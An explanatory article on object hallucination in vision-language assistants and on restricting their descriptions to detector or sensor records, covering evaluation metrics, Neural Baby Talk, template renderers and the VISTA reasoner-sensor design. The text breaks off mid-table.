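# Grounding in multimodal assistants: limiting what an AI says to what its sensors detect

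## How an assistant comes to describe things that are not there

A multimodal assistant is a program that answers questions about images, video or other sensor data in ordinary language. For example, someone might photograph a kitchen and ask what is in it. Most of these assistants run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Their replies sometimes mention objects that are absent, such as a chair in a kitchen without one, and these wrong replies read as smoothly as correct ones.

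Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a statement about the input that the input does not support. Much of their work concerns object hallucination (naming an object that is absent), partly because it is the easiest kind to count. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) lists another kind, in which wrong properties are given to objects that are in the picture. Someone looking at the photo will usually catch such mistakes, but a blind user or a robot acting on the description has no easy way to.

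"Grounding" means tying what an assistant says to what its sensors detect. One way to build this limit into the system is to have a separate perception program list what it has found, and to let the assistant state only what is on the list. Whether this restriction is worthwhile depends largely on where the errors come from.

### From pixels to words

Most VLMs with public designs share the same basic structure. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, a family of models from Alibaba. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its visual content. A small network called the merger then compresses each 2×2 block of neighbouring vectors into one visual token, a vector in the format that the language model uses for pieces of text. An ordinary large language model receives these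 visual tokens together with the tokens of the user's question.

Multimodal models compress images considerably. According to *VTCBench* (2025), the number of tokens Qwen3-VL uses for an image is its height times its width in pixels, divided by 16 × 16 × 4. A photo of 896 by 896 pixels, or about 800,000 pixels, becomes 784 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens for an image, and that these tokens can draw on one another but not on a question that comes after the image. Gemma 3 therefore encodes a photo of a kitchen in the same way whether the user then asks about the oven or the colour of the walls. If the encoding loses the edge of a knife, rephrasing the question will not recover it unless the system also crops the photo and encodes the crop afresh.

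Once the visual tokens exist, the language model handles them much as it handles words. In Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, the vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. (Qwen3-VL adds some visual information again in the first three layers of the language model, which gives the image more ways in but does not change the procedure that follows.) The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

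P(next token | visual tokens, question, answer so far)

and the program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the answer and runs the computation again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred such rounds.

No step in this loop checks a word against the photograph after the model writes it. The image affects the answer only through the visual tokens, which make some words more probable and others less, just as the question and the answer so far do. If the words "a kitchen with a stove and a" alone make "sink" very probable, the model can write "sink" with hardly any influence from the picture.

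### The language prior

A model's language prior is what it predicts from text statistics alone, regardless of the image. A VLM has a strong one because its developers usually start from a language model already trained on text. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's multimodal training, for example, Qwen Team trained only the merger and left the vision encoder and language model unchanged. It then trained all the components together.

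The prior is often useful because it supplies grammar and the knowledge that a thing with four burners is a stove. It can also let a model answer a question about a picture without the picture. For this reason, when Qwen Team prepared training data, they discarded every illustrated mathematics problem that one of their models could solve with the image removed, because such problems would not have required the model to use the image.

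The errors of VLMs are what one would expect if the prior were supplying objects. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested that year's models on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. They examined which absent objects four of the models named in photos containing a dining table. On average, between 56% and 66% of these hallucinated objects came from the ten categories that most often appear with a dining table.

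That finding could reflect an error in the vision encoder rather than the language prior, because a dark shape beside a table may really look like a chair. To separate the two explanations, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistakes as a captioning system. One system described a plate with no fork as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only model had predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model's first guess for the last word was "fork".

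Rohrbach and colleagues then removed components from one captioning system step by step. Across the resulting versions, the share of named objects that were hallucinated ranged from 7.5% to about 18%. As that share rose, the errors became less like those of the image-only model and more like those of the text-only model. Hallucinated objects also tended to come late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence, when the language prior already had some text to draw on.

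These captioning systems are ancient by the standards of the field, and their error rates say nothing about an assistant in 2026. The mechanism has a more recent test, though. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, ran VLMs twice at each step, once normally and once with the visual features set to zero, and recorded for a word w the difference

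Δ(w) = log P(w | image and text) − log P(w | text alone).

A large positive value means the image made the word more likely, while a value near zero means the model would have produced the word from the text anyway. In LLaVA-1.5, a small open VLM, the average fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second half. If these are natural logarithms, the image made the words about 50% more likely in the first half and about 7% more likely in the second. In Shikra, another small model, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

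The influence of the image appears to fade in these models as the text grows, which leaves room for errors, but the score of a single word is poor evidence that the word is false. Once a description has mentioned a kitchen and a stove, those words carry information from the picture, so a sink that really is there will get a low score too. Low scores in the second half of a description therefore do not show that it is mostly invention. When Zhao and colleagues used the score to tell hallucinated words from sound ones on 50 images, it reached 0.588 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

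One error can also lead to another. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captions from an ordinary system with those from a version that could not name absent objects. After the ordinary system wrote a hallucinated word, the words that followed differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time. They saw a hallucinated "cat" lead to a hallucinated "chair", and a hallucinated "dog" lead to "frisbee".

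### Three meanings of "grounding"

Nearly everyone who tries to fix this problem says they are grounding the model, but they mean at least three different things by it.

In the first sense, grounding is a training objective. The developer shows the model which region of an image a word or phrase refers to and rewards it for linking them correctly. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) found that this had little to no effect on object hallucination when the models wrote open captions, though it plausibly teaches them to attend to the picture. They argued that earlier studies found better results because they used yes/no questions and COCO images that the models had already seen in training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extra training signal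 that works on individual image patches. It raised accuracy on yes/no questions about objects, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on phrases that pick out objects lowered it. But this test also used yes/no questions on COCO images, so the same objection applies. However large the effect, training only changes probabilities, so the model can still name an object that is not there.

Grounding can also mean an output format in which the answer gives the locations of the objects it mentions. Qwen3-VL can give a box or a point for an object, with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. This makes the answer easier to check, since a reader can look at one part of a photo instead of searching all of it. However, the model generates the coordinates by the same next-token prediction as the words, so if it writes "chair" where there is none, it can also write a box for it.

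The third sense is a restriction on what the assistant may say, and it is the only one of the three that limits the output by construction. Rohrbach and colleagues built a small example for their comparison. If one of COCO's 80 kinds of object was absent from an image, they set the probability of their captioning system choosing a word for it to almost zero. The system therefore could not hallucinate an object from those 80 categories, however strong its language prior.

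The restriction relied on human labels to decide what was absent, which no working assistant has. Even with those labels, it could also remove correct details. For one photo, the ordinary system wrote that a cat was lying on the ground with a frisbee. The animal was not a cat, but the frisbee was there. The restricted system wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground", which is correct but leaves out the frisbee. A working assistant has to replace the human labels with a program, and that program's mistakes then affect its descriptions.

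### Detectors and perception records

For objects in images the program is usually a detector, which returns labelled regions of an image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Older detectors work from a fixed list of labels, such as COCO's 80. An open-vocabulary detector accepts labels as text, so that a user can ask it for a "corkscrew" that nobody put on a list in advance. Grounding DINO is a well-known one. (Qwen Team used it to help draw the boxes in their training data, and then filtered out the annotations with low confidence. Detectors thus also have a part in the making of VLMs that will later run without one.)

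A detector tends to return many doubtful regions along with the good ones, so the developer sets a threshold and ignores any that score below it. Raising the threshold removes false detections but also some true ones. Developers can't assume that a detector is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9 unless someone has checked this on images like the ones in use.

A detection that passes the threshold can become a perception record, which is one structured entry with a label, a value, a place, a time and a score. The format isn't specific to cameras. The records below are invented examples that show the range of possible entries.

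| Source | Label | Value | Place | Time | Score or tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | cup | 1 | box in the photo | 14:02:07 | 0.78 |
| Text reader | printed text | "SUGAR" | label on a jar | 14:02:07 | 0.96 |
| Depth camera | nearest surface | 1.3 m | straight ahead | 14:02:07 | ± 2 cm |
| Motion sensor | movement | yes | hallway | 14:02:05 | none |
| Force sensor in a robot's gripper | grip force | 6.2 N | left finger | 14:02:09 | ± 0.1 N |

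In a restricted answer, each factual claim must come from such a record. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. How much the assistant can say depends on the sensor. The force record supports the claim that the gripper is pressing on something with about six newtons, but not that the object is a cup. The motion record supports "something moved in the hallway at 14:02". An assistant that turned this into "someone walked into the hallway" would be adding a person whom no sensor recorded, because of the same language prior that causes errors in descriptions of photos.

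### An invented kitchen

The following example uses an imaginary photo, and its numbers are meant to illustrate the arithmetic, not to serve as evidence.

The photo shows a person, a table, a cup, a knife and an oven. A detector finds all of them except the oven, with quite different scores. A VLM working directly from the image names six objects in a free-form answer, meaning one with no outside limit on its claims. A second assistant gives a restricted answer, using only the detector's records that meet a score threshold of 0.5.

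| Object | In the photo | Detector score | Free-form answer | Restricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | yes | 0.94 | named | named |
| table | yes | 0.91 | named | named |
| cup | yes | 0.78 | named | named |
| knife | yes | 0.41 | named | not named |
| oven | yes | none | not named | not named |
| bowl | no | none | named | not named |
| chair | no | none | named | not named |

The free-form answer wrongly adds a bowl and a chair, which typically go with a table. The restricted answer adds nothing false but leaves out a knife.

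### Counting the errors

The usual measure for the first kind of failure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has two versions:

CHAIR-i = named objects that are absent from the image / all named objects

CHAIR-s = captions that name at least one absent object / all captions

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets CHAIR-i as the probability that an object the model names is a hallucination. In the kitchen example, CHAIR-i is 2/6 for the free-form answer and 0/3 for the restricted one. CHAIR-s can only be 0 or 1 here because there is one caption on each side, and it is 1 for the free-form answer and 0 for the restricted one.

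The formula is harder to apply than it looks. Rohrbach and colleagues counted only COCO's 80 kinds of object. They used a list of synonyms, so that "player" counted as a person, and made sure that a hot dog did not count as a dog. To decide what was in an image, they combined the object labels with the human captions, because using either source alone counted some true statements as hallucinations. Labellers mark a "dining table" but skip a coffee table that a caption writer would call a table, and caption writers leave out much of what is in view.

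Benchmarks also differ in how they combine results from many images. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that CHAIR on COCO pools the objects from all the captions, while the newer benchmark AMBER scores each image and then averages the scores. Suppose one answer names two objects, one of them absent, and another names eight, all present. Pooling gives 1/10, or 10%, while averaging the two answers' scores (50% and 0%) gives 25%. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when both are called CHAIR-i.

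An assistant that names one obvious object and stops will have an excellent CHAIR score, which is why CHAIR needs a companion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, supplied one, which they called Cover:

coverage = objects present in the image that the answer names / all objects present in the image

A good answer should keep hallucination low without losing much coverage. In the kitchen photo, the free-form answer covers 4/5 of the objects and the restricted answer covers 3/5, because the restricted answer leaves out the knife. Lowering the detection threshold to 0.4 would include the knife and raise the restricted answer's coverage to 4/5, still with no hallucination, but in the next photo the same threshold might include a false detection with a score of 0.43. No threshold would add the oven, because the detector never returned it.

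POPE instead uses questions about one object at a time. Li and colleagues designed it because CHAIR scores shifted with the wording of the prompt. The tester shows the model an image and asks "Is there a chair in the image?", then does the same for several other objects, half of them present and half absent. The original version had six questions for each of 500 images. The tester chooses the absent objects in one of three ways. Random sampling takes any absent object, popular sampling takes the absent objects most common in the whole collection, and adversarial sampling takes those that most often appear together with what is in the picture. The adversarial questions directly target the language prior, and the models that Li and colleagues tested mostly did worst on them.

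The scores are standard ones for yes/no tests:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions about objects that are present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a tester asks the kitchen VLM about three objects that are present, the person, the cup and the knife, and three that are not, a chair, a bowl and a fork. If the model says yes to the five it named before and no to the fork, its accuracy is 4/6, its precision 3/5, its recall 3/3 and its F1 0.75. Li and colleagues also report the share of "yes" answers. Three of the five models they tested said yes to at least 95% of the questions. Such a model gets only about half the answers right, but its F1 of around 0.67 can look respectable if the share of "yes" answers isn't reported with it.

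A model could in principle be good at answering questions but bad at writing descriptions, or the reverse. Li and colleagues checked whether the answers of two of their models matched their captions. When asked whether objects were present, the first model answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. The second answered "no" for 1,445, five of which appeared in its captions. These results are reassuring for those two models, but both measures have weaknesses that matter when they are used to compare restricted answers with free-form ones.

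### Restrict, check or train

In the kitchen example, one answer adds a chair and the other omits a knife. There are three broad positions on what a developer should do about such errors. The first is to restrict what the assistant says, so that every factual claim comes from a perception record and anything no sensor recorded is left out. The second is to let the VLM write a free-form answer and have a verifier, a component that judges whether the image supports a claim, check it before the user reads it. The third is to train the VLM, in the hope that a single model can learn to use the image well enough that its free-form answers need neither a perception record nor a verifier.

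## The case for restriction: sentences filled in from detector output

*Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) discusses a photo of a puppy sitting at a table with a cake. Object detectors of the time could find both the table and the cake, but an ordinary captioning system wrote "A dog is sitting on a couch with a toy". Dogs often sit on couches with toys, and someone squinting at the photo might accept that caption. Lu and colleagues concluded that the caption should name what the detector had found "as opposed to letting the language model hallucinate a couch and a toy".

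Under a strict version of this restriction, perception supplies every object and the language component only arranges them into sentences. The captions may be dull, but they can't include the word "couch" unless a detector reported a couch. Researchers built something close to this years before captioning systems became fluent.

### Baby Talk

*Baby Talk* (Kulkarni, Premraj and colleagues, 2011) described a system with 24 detectors for objects such as people, dogs and dining tables, and six more for backgrounds such as sky, grass and road. Classifiers scored each detected region for 21 attributes, including "brown", "furry" and "wooden". For each pair of regions, geometric formulas scored 16 prepositions. The score for "above", for example, was the share of one region that lay above the box around the other.

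Kulkarni and colleagues' system chose the combination of labels with the best total score and put it into templates, such as "This is a photograph of" followed by a number and an object. The sentences had to use exactly the nouns, adjectives and prepositions in that combination, and the generator could add only function words such as "there", "is" and "the". One result begins "There are one dining table, one chair and two windows."

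Text statistics still had some influence. Kulkarni and colleagues used Flickr photo descriptions and Google search result counts to estimate how often an adjective goes with a noun, or a preposition with a pair of nouns, and these estimates counted towards the total score. They could tip the choice between candidate labels, for instance towards "brown dog", but could not add an object that no detector had reported.

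On a scale from 1 to 4, human judges gave the template sentences an average of 3.49 for overall quality. A version in which a small language model picked the function words, often ungrammatically, got 2.77. The chosen labels got 2.85 for how well they described the image, where 3 meant "good with some errors". So the weak point was perception, and when the detectors were wrong, the templates repeated their errors in sentences like "The furry road is in the furry cat." Other sentences left out an object that a detector had missed, or described a horse as feathered.

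In *BabyTalk* (Kulkarni, Premraj and colleagues, 2013), a longer version of the work, people saw two descriptions of the same photo and picked the more appropriate one. They preferred the template sentences 61.9% of the time over those from a system that detected objects and then added plausible verbs from text statistics, and 80% of the time over those from a system that reused whole sentences written for similar photos. This is early evidence that people like descriptions tied to detections, but the comparison mixes truthfulness with detail, since the template descriptions averaged 24 words and the rivals' averaged seven and nine. The test also had a disadvantage for the template system, which wrote nothing when its detectors found nothing. Kulkarni and colleagues counted those cases as losses.

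They conceded that the sentences sounded "somewhat robotic" and left actions and scenes to future work. Neural captioning systems soon wrote much more natural sentences, but they also mentioned couches that weren't in the image, as described above. Neural Baby Talk was an attempt to produce natural sentences while still using a detector.

### How Neural Baby Talk chooses a word

Neural Baby Talk writes a caption one word at a time, as a VLM does, but before each word it decides whether the word should describe a detected region or come from the language model.

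A detector first proposes regions of the image, and the system keeps those with a confidence score of at least 0.5. It represents each region i by a vector v_i that combines the region's appearance, its position and its detected label. A recurrent network, the kind of language model that captioning systems used at the time, meanwhile keeps a vector h that summarises the caption so far together with features of the image. A component called the pointer then scores every region:

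u_i = wᵀ tanh(W_v v_i + W_z h)

Here w, W_v and W_z are weights the system learns in training. A high score means the region is a good fit for the next word in the sentence. For example, the table should score high after "A puppy is sitting at a".

Many words in a caption, such as "is" and "with", don't describe a region. For these words, the system has an extra candidate called the visual sentinel, a vector it computes from the recurrent network's memory. The system scores the sentinel in much the same way as the regions, and a softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. If the system picks the sentinel, it takes an ordinary word from a vocabulary of 9,587 (for the version trained on COCO). If it picks a region, it leaves a slot in the sentence that points to that region. The template for the puppy photo is "A REGION-17 is sitting at a REGION-123 with a REGION-3".

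The model fills each slot starting from the detector's label for that region. Detectors return broad, singular labels such as "dog", but people write "puppy" or "dogs". Two small classifiers therefore determine whether the word should be plural and whether a more specific name fits better. Lu and colleagues listed 413 more specific names for COCO's 80 categories. With the slots filled, the caption reads "A puppy is sitting at a table with a cake."

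Lu and colleagues write the probability of the next word as a product of two factors:

p(y_t | y_1 … y_t−1, I) = p(y_t | r_t, y_1 … y_t−1, I) × p(r_t | y_1 … y_t−1, I)

In this formula, y_t is the next word, I is the image, and r_t is either a region or the sentinel. The first factor is the probability of the word given r_t, and the second is the probability of choosing r_t.

In the invented kitchen photo, the person, the table and the cup score above the 0.5 threshold, while the knife scores 0.41 and gets no region. Suppose the caption so far is "A person at a table with a", and the pointer gives probabilities of 0.70 to the cup, 0.03 to the table, 0.02 to the person and 0.25 to the sentinel. For the cup's region, say the singular has a probability of 0.9 and the name "cup", rather than "mug", has 0.8. Among ordinary words, say "bowl" has 0.10 and "knife" has 0.04.

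| Next word | Chosen source | Probability of the source | Probability of the word, given the source | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | the cup's region | 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.504 |
| bowl | sentinel | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| knife | sentinel | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

"Cup" is about twenty times as likely as "bowl", the invented object in the free-form answer, but the probability of "bowl" is not zero.

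### Swapping the detector

Since the detector is a separate part, a developer can replace it and keep the rest. Lu and colleagues show this with a photo of a teddy bear at a table. With a weak detector that could detect only "person" and "sandwich", the system wrote "A person is sitting at a table with a sandwich." With a detector for COCO's 80 categories, the caption mentioned a teddy bear instead of a person and a plate of food instead of a sandwich. A third detector recognised "Mr. Ted" and "pie", words that did not appear in the training captions, and the new caption began "A Mr. Ted sitting at a table with a pie".

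This design is attractive because a better detector improves the captions at once, and someone can often trace a wrong noun to a particular region and label and inspect them. However, a detector that has no label for teddy bears can label one as a person, as the first caption shows.

### How well the captions did

Restricting Neural Baby Talk to filling in sentences from detector output did not make its captions noticeably less like human ones. On COCO's standard test, it scored 107.2 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles those people wrote for the same image. Free-form systems trained on comparable terms scored between 101.3 and 108.5. When Lu and colleagues replaced the detector's output with human-labelled regions, the score rose only to 108.9. On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photos, Neural Baby Talk scored 57.5 and the best rival scored 53.1. Human-labelled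 regions raised Neural Baby Talk's score there to 64.8.

If the argument for using a detector is right, it should help more in unusual scenes, where the language prior is a poor guide. To test this, Lu and colleagues rearranged COCO so that certain pairs of objects, such as a cat and a remote control, appeared together only in the test images. They then counted how often a caption named both objects. Neural Baby Talk did so for 42.4% of the images, and the better of two free-form systems for 39.7%. With human-labelled regions, Neural Baby Talk still reached only 45.7%. Most of its failures therefore had little to do with detection, since it wrote about something else even when the right regions were available.

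The test on unfamiliar objects supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues withheld all training captions for images containing any of eight kinds of object, including buses, pizzas and zebras, although the detector could still recognize all eight. They used F1 to score whether captions named the withheld objects. Neural Baby Talk averaged 53.2 when it chose the most likely word at each step, below the best earlier system's 55.7. Its average rose to 70.3 when they added a search procedure that forces the top two detected objects into the caption. For tennis rackets, the same procedure raised the score from 19.0 to 74.8. An assistant that must not leave things out may need rules for what it has to mention as well as for what it may mention.

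The test covers only eight categories, and Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *nocaps* that its designers had deliberately picked objects similar to familiar ones. A zebra, for example, looks much like a horse. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues built a benchmark with nearly 400 kinds of object that seldom or never occur in COCO's captions, and ran Neural Baby Talk on it with a suitable detector. Neural Baby Talk did better than a system trained only on COCO captions, but still fell well short of people.

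### Did restriction reduce hallucination?

CIDEr scores captions by their similarity to human captions, so a caption can score well and still name an object that isn't in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues used CHAIR to measure hallucination directly in Neural Baby Talk and several free-form systems on the standard COCO test. The figures below are for versions trained in the usual way, to predict the next word of human captions.

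| System | What it gets from the image | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | whole-image features at every word | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| FC | whole-image features at the start | 15.4% | 11.0% |
| Att2In | features from a grid of image areas | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| TopDown | features from a grid of image areas | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| TopDown-BB | features from a detector's regions | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Neural Baby Talk | a detector's regions and labels | 7.4% | 5.4% |

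Neural Baby Talk has the lowest rates, but the most informative comparison is with TopDown-BB, which also uses a detector's regions but generates its words freely. Neural Baby Talk's rates are lower by 0.9 percentage points in CHAIR-s and 0.5 in CHAIR-i, and even that difference may not come from the slots. Its detector was trained on COCO, the source of the test images, while TopDown-BB's was trained on another dataset, which Rohrbach and colleagues suggest could explain the gap. TopDown-BB also had the better CIDEr score, 113.7 against 105.1.

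Changes in training had larger effects than the slots did. In tests by Rohrbach and colleagues, training TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised its CHAIR-s from 8.4% to 13.6%. Neural Baby Talk looks much better on images with unfamiliar pairs of objects, with a CHAIR-s of 6.2% against 11.3% for TopDown, but Rohrbach and colleagues call this comparison "not completely fair" because the detector had seen the test images during training.

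These figures are old, but they raise a question about the design. If detections fill the slots, why does one caption in fourteen still name an object that isn't in the image?

### Words that no detector supplies

Some of the errors must be false detections, which the slots pass on. The rest can come through the sentinel. Lu and colleagues left object names in the ordinary vocabulary, so the system can write "bowl" the same way it writes "with". In their teddy bear example, the weak detector could detect only people and sandwiches, yet the caption mentions a table, so that word must have come from the ordinary vocabulary. The table was in the image, but no detector had confirmed it.

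The training procedure even encourages this. When a human caption mentions a cat but the detector has found no matching region, Lu and colleagues train the system to produce "cat" as an ordinary word. The system thus learns to name objects without the detector's support in cases where the detector has failed. The word can still be based on the image, because the recurrent network also receives image features, but no perception record supports it.

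CHAIR counts detector errors and language-model errors alike. One of Rohrbach and colleagues' photos shows a woman talking on a phone. Neural Baby Talk wrongly added that she was sitting on a bench, but TopDown did not. For another photo, both systems wrote "A kitchen with a stove and a sink", although there was no sink. A reader can't tell from either caption whether the detector or the language model caused the error.

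A developer could close part of the gap by barring the detector's category names from the ordinary vocabulary. The system could then write "bowl" only if it tied the word to a detected region. It would lose some correct words, such as "table" in the example above, and it could still name anything outside the detector's categories without a region.

Verbs and relations are harder to ground. In "A puppy is sitting at a table with a cake", the detector supports the three nouns, but the language model supplied "sitting at" and "with". Neural Baby Talk is less strict here than its predecessor, which computed prepositions from box positions. For the kitchen photo, it could write "A person drinking from a cup at a table" when the cup is untouched at the far end. All the nouns would be right and CHAIR would be zero, but the main claim, that the person is drinking, would be false. Under the definition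 of a restricted answer, that claim needs its own record, which a detector that returns labelled boxes cannot provide.

### A grammar with no free words

*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a free language model writes none of the words. The system gives short written descriptions of where things are to a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. The descriptions are training captions for robots, not answers for users, but the method of writing them would suit a restricted assistant.

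Several perception tools produce a record of the positions and relative depths of the robot's gripper and the objects that matter for the task. In one example, the gripper is at pixel (128, 96) and a white mug is at (170, 140). A component called the renderer then turns the record into text, such as a statement that the mug is 42 pixels to the right of the gripper and 44 below it. Yang and colleagues restrict the renderer's output to "a fixed grammar of slots and paraphrase choices (never free continuation)". The renderer can write "to the left of" by subtracting coordinates in the record, but it has no slot for "drinking from".

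A fixed grammar can include more than one template. The renderer can use coordinates or a phrase such as "lower-right", describe the scene from the gripper's viewpoint or the table's, and choose among six to ten synonyms for each spatial relation. Yang and colleagues use 24 wordings per record. With one template, their robot model succeeded in 95.8% of simulated tasks under the original instructions but in 77.2% when they reworded the instructions. With varied wordings, the success rates were 97.4% and 94.6%.

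Using more wordings also raises the risk of changing the meaning by accident, particularly as Yang and colleagues used a language model to extend their lists of synonyms. They therefore added a round-trip check, in which simple pattern rules extract the offset between gripper and object and the comparison of their depths from each finished sentence. The system discards the sentence if the result differs from the original record by more than 5 pixels, or by 0.02 on a depth scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 3–4% of the language model's paraphrases, typically ones where a synonym had reversed a relation, such as "in front of" for "behind". The rules are fixed, not learned, so the check can't introduce made-up details.

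The check covers only those two quantities. A sentence with the right offset but the wrong object name could pass, and one that says only "lower-right" contains no pixel distance to recover. One published example looks wrong by the paper's own definitions. Depth runs from 0 (far) to 1 (near), so the mug at 0.79 is nearer than the gripper at 0.71, but both sample sentences call the mug farther away. This may be a slip in the write-up, but it illustrates how a round-trip check can score a false sentence as a perfect match if the renderer and the rules share a wrong convention.

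The description of the renderer is also not quite consistent. An appendix gives its prompt, which instructs Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM, to rewrite the record in natural language and "not introduce facts not present" in the input. An unconstrained language model can fail to follow that instruction. If the system produced its sentences this way, their fidelity depends more on the round-trip check than on the grammar.

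The system gives no position for completely hidden objects, and it states exact coordinates only when it has a reliable source for them. But when detection is uncertain, the system fills in its records by querying a VLM for the object's location. This happened at 9% to 16% of the recorded moments, depending on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in a sufficiently unfamiliar scene, the tools may return misleading evidence, which the robot would accept as correct and act on.

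## The case for restriction: a language model that reads sensor reports instead of the image

Slots and templates work for descriptions, but users also ask questions that no template covers. Someone with the kitchen photo might ask, "Is there anything here I could drink from?" The detector has reported a cup, and a language model can connect cups with drinking. A looser form of restriction therefore passes the perception records to a language model as text and lets it answer in its own words, without ever giving it the image.

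### From sensor to sentence

A system of this kind has five steps, shown here with the invented kitchen photo:

1. Sense: a detector, text reader or other sensor examines the photo and returns what it finds.
2. Serialise: a program writes each finding as a line of text with an identifier, such as "r3: cup, score 0.78".
3. Query: the language model receives the user's question and the records. In some systems it can also request more information, such as a count or a colour.
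4. Answer: the model writes "Yes, there is a cup."
5. Log: the system stores which record supports which sentence, in this case r3 for the only sentence.

The log makes it easier to spot details the model has added. If the model writes "Yes, there is a cup of coffee on the table" instead, the records support the cup and the table but not the coffee, and checking "on" would require comparing the two boxes. The model needs no record to say that people drink from cups, because that is general knowledge and not a claim about this photo.

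If the model never receives the image, everything it learns about the photo arrives as text, which a developer can store and read. The model still has a language prior, though. After reading about a table and a cup, it may assign a chair as high a probability as Rohrbach and colleagues' text-only model assigned a fork.

### VISTA: a vision-language model as the sensor

*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes VISTA, a system that uses a VLM as its sensor and is designed to stop misleading cues in an image from influencing the answer. In one example, the question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when it worked end to end, with one model taking the image and the question and giving the answer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the scaffolding and the men's clothes, since the model never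 checked what the men were doing.

VISTA splits the work between a text-only language model, the reasoner, and a VLM, the sensor. The reasoner is Qwen2.5-7B. At each step it writes down its thinking and then either a query for the sensor or a final answer, and a rule-based parser extracts whichever it is. The information available to each model is

sensor's reply = S(image, current query)

reasoner's next step = R(user's question, all earlier steps and replies)

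The sensor receives the user's question and earlier queries only if the reasoner repeats them. The loop ends with an answer or after 24 rounds.

The sensor's prompt permits six kinds of query, shown here with invented examples for the kitchen photo:

| Kind of query | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether something is there | "Can you see an oven?" |
| Basic properties | "What colour is the cup?" |
| Position | "What is next to the knife?" |
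| Simple activities | "Is the person sitting down?" |
| Text and symbols | "What is printed on the cup?" |
| Counting | "How many knives can you see?" |

The sensor may also give one short overview of the scene. It should reply to any query that needs inference, outside knowledge or interpretation with the fixed sentence "I cannot answer this question." For example, human annotators marked "What mode of transportation did the person use to get here?" as a query to refuse.

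After a refusal, the reasoner has to send a simpler query or use the replies it already has. One question has four options for what a man with a moustache is about to do near a bus. The reasoner queried what he was doing, then whether he was getting on, getting off or just standing nearby, and the sensor returned that he appeared to be getting off. A query about what he was about to do returned a refusal. The reasoner chose "get off". An end-to-end VLM chose "board bus", and its output mentioned that other people were walking towards the bus.

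### Training the reasoner

Ye and colleagues trained only the reasoner and left the sensor unchanged. They wanted questions that take several steps to answer and require the image. After a first filter left 2,118 questions, they gave these to three language models without the images and discarded any that at least one model got right twice. They used 641 of the remaining 691 for training.

They trained with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The reasoner makes eight attempts at each question, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The training procedure then computes for each attempt

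advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

and makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the answer follows from the sensor's replies. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful chain of queries.

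Ye and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that VISTA will do about as well on new questions as on its training questions. If T is the number of rounds and K the number of different replies the sensor can give, including a refusal, the expected gap between the two error rates is at most

√(2 × T × ln K)

The formula matches the intuition that a narrow channel leaves less room for accidental patterns, but the limit it gives is too loose to use. The gap cannot exceed 1, and even for a single round with two possible replies, the formula's limit is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. The case for VISTA therefore depends on experiments.

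### How VISTA compares with end-to-end models

Ye and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests. SpuriVerse has 1,200 questions built around misleading cues, MMVP has pairs of images that vision encoders tend to confuse, and SeedBench covers everyday scenes. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was both the end-to-end model and VISTA's sensor.

| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench (882 questions) |
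|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, direct answer | 37.5 | 51.3 | 75.3 |
| End-to-end, step-by-step reasoning | 47.4 | 52.7 | 77.6 |
| End-to-end, trained with GRPO | 44.5 | 53.3 | 78.0 |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.3 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.8 | 50.0 | 76.4 |

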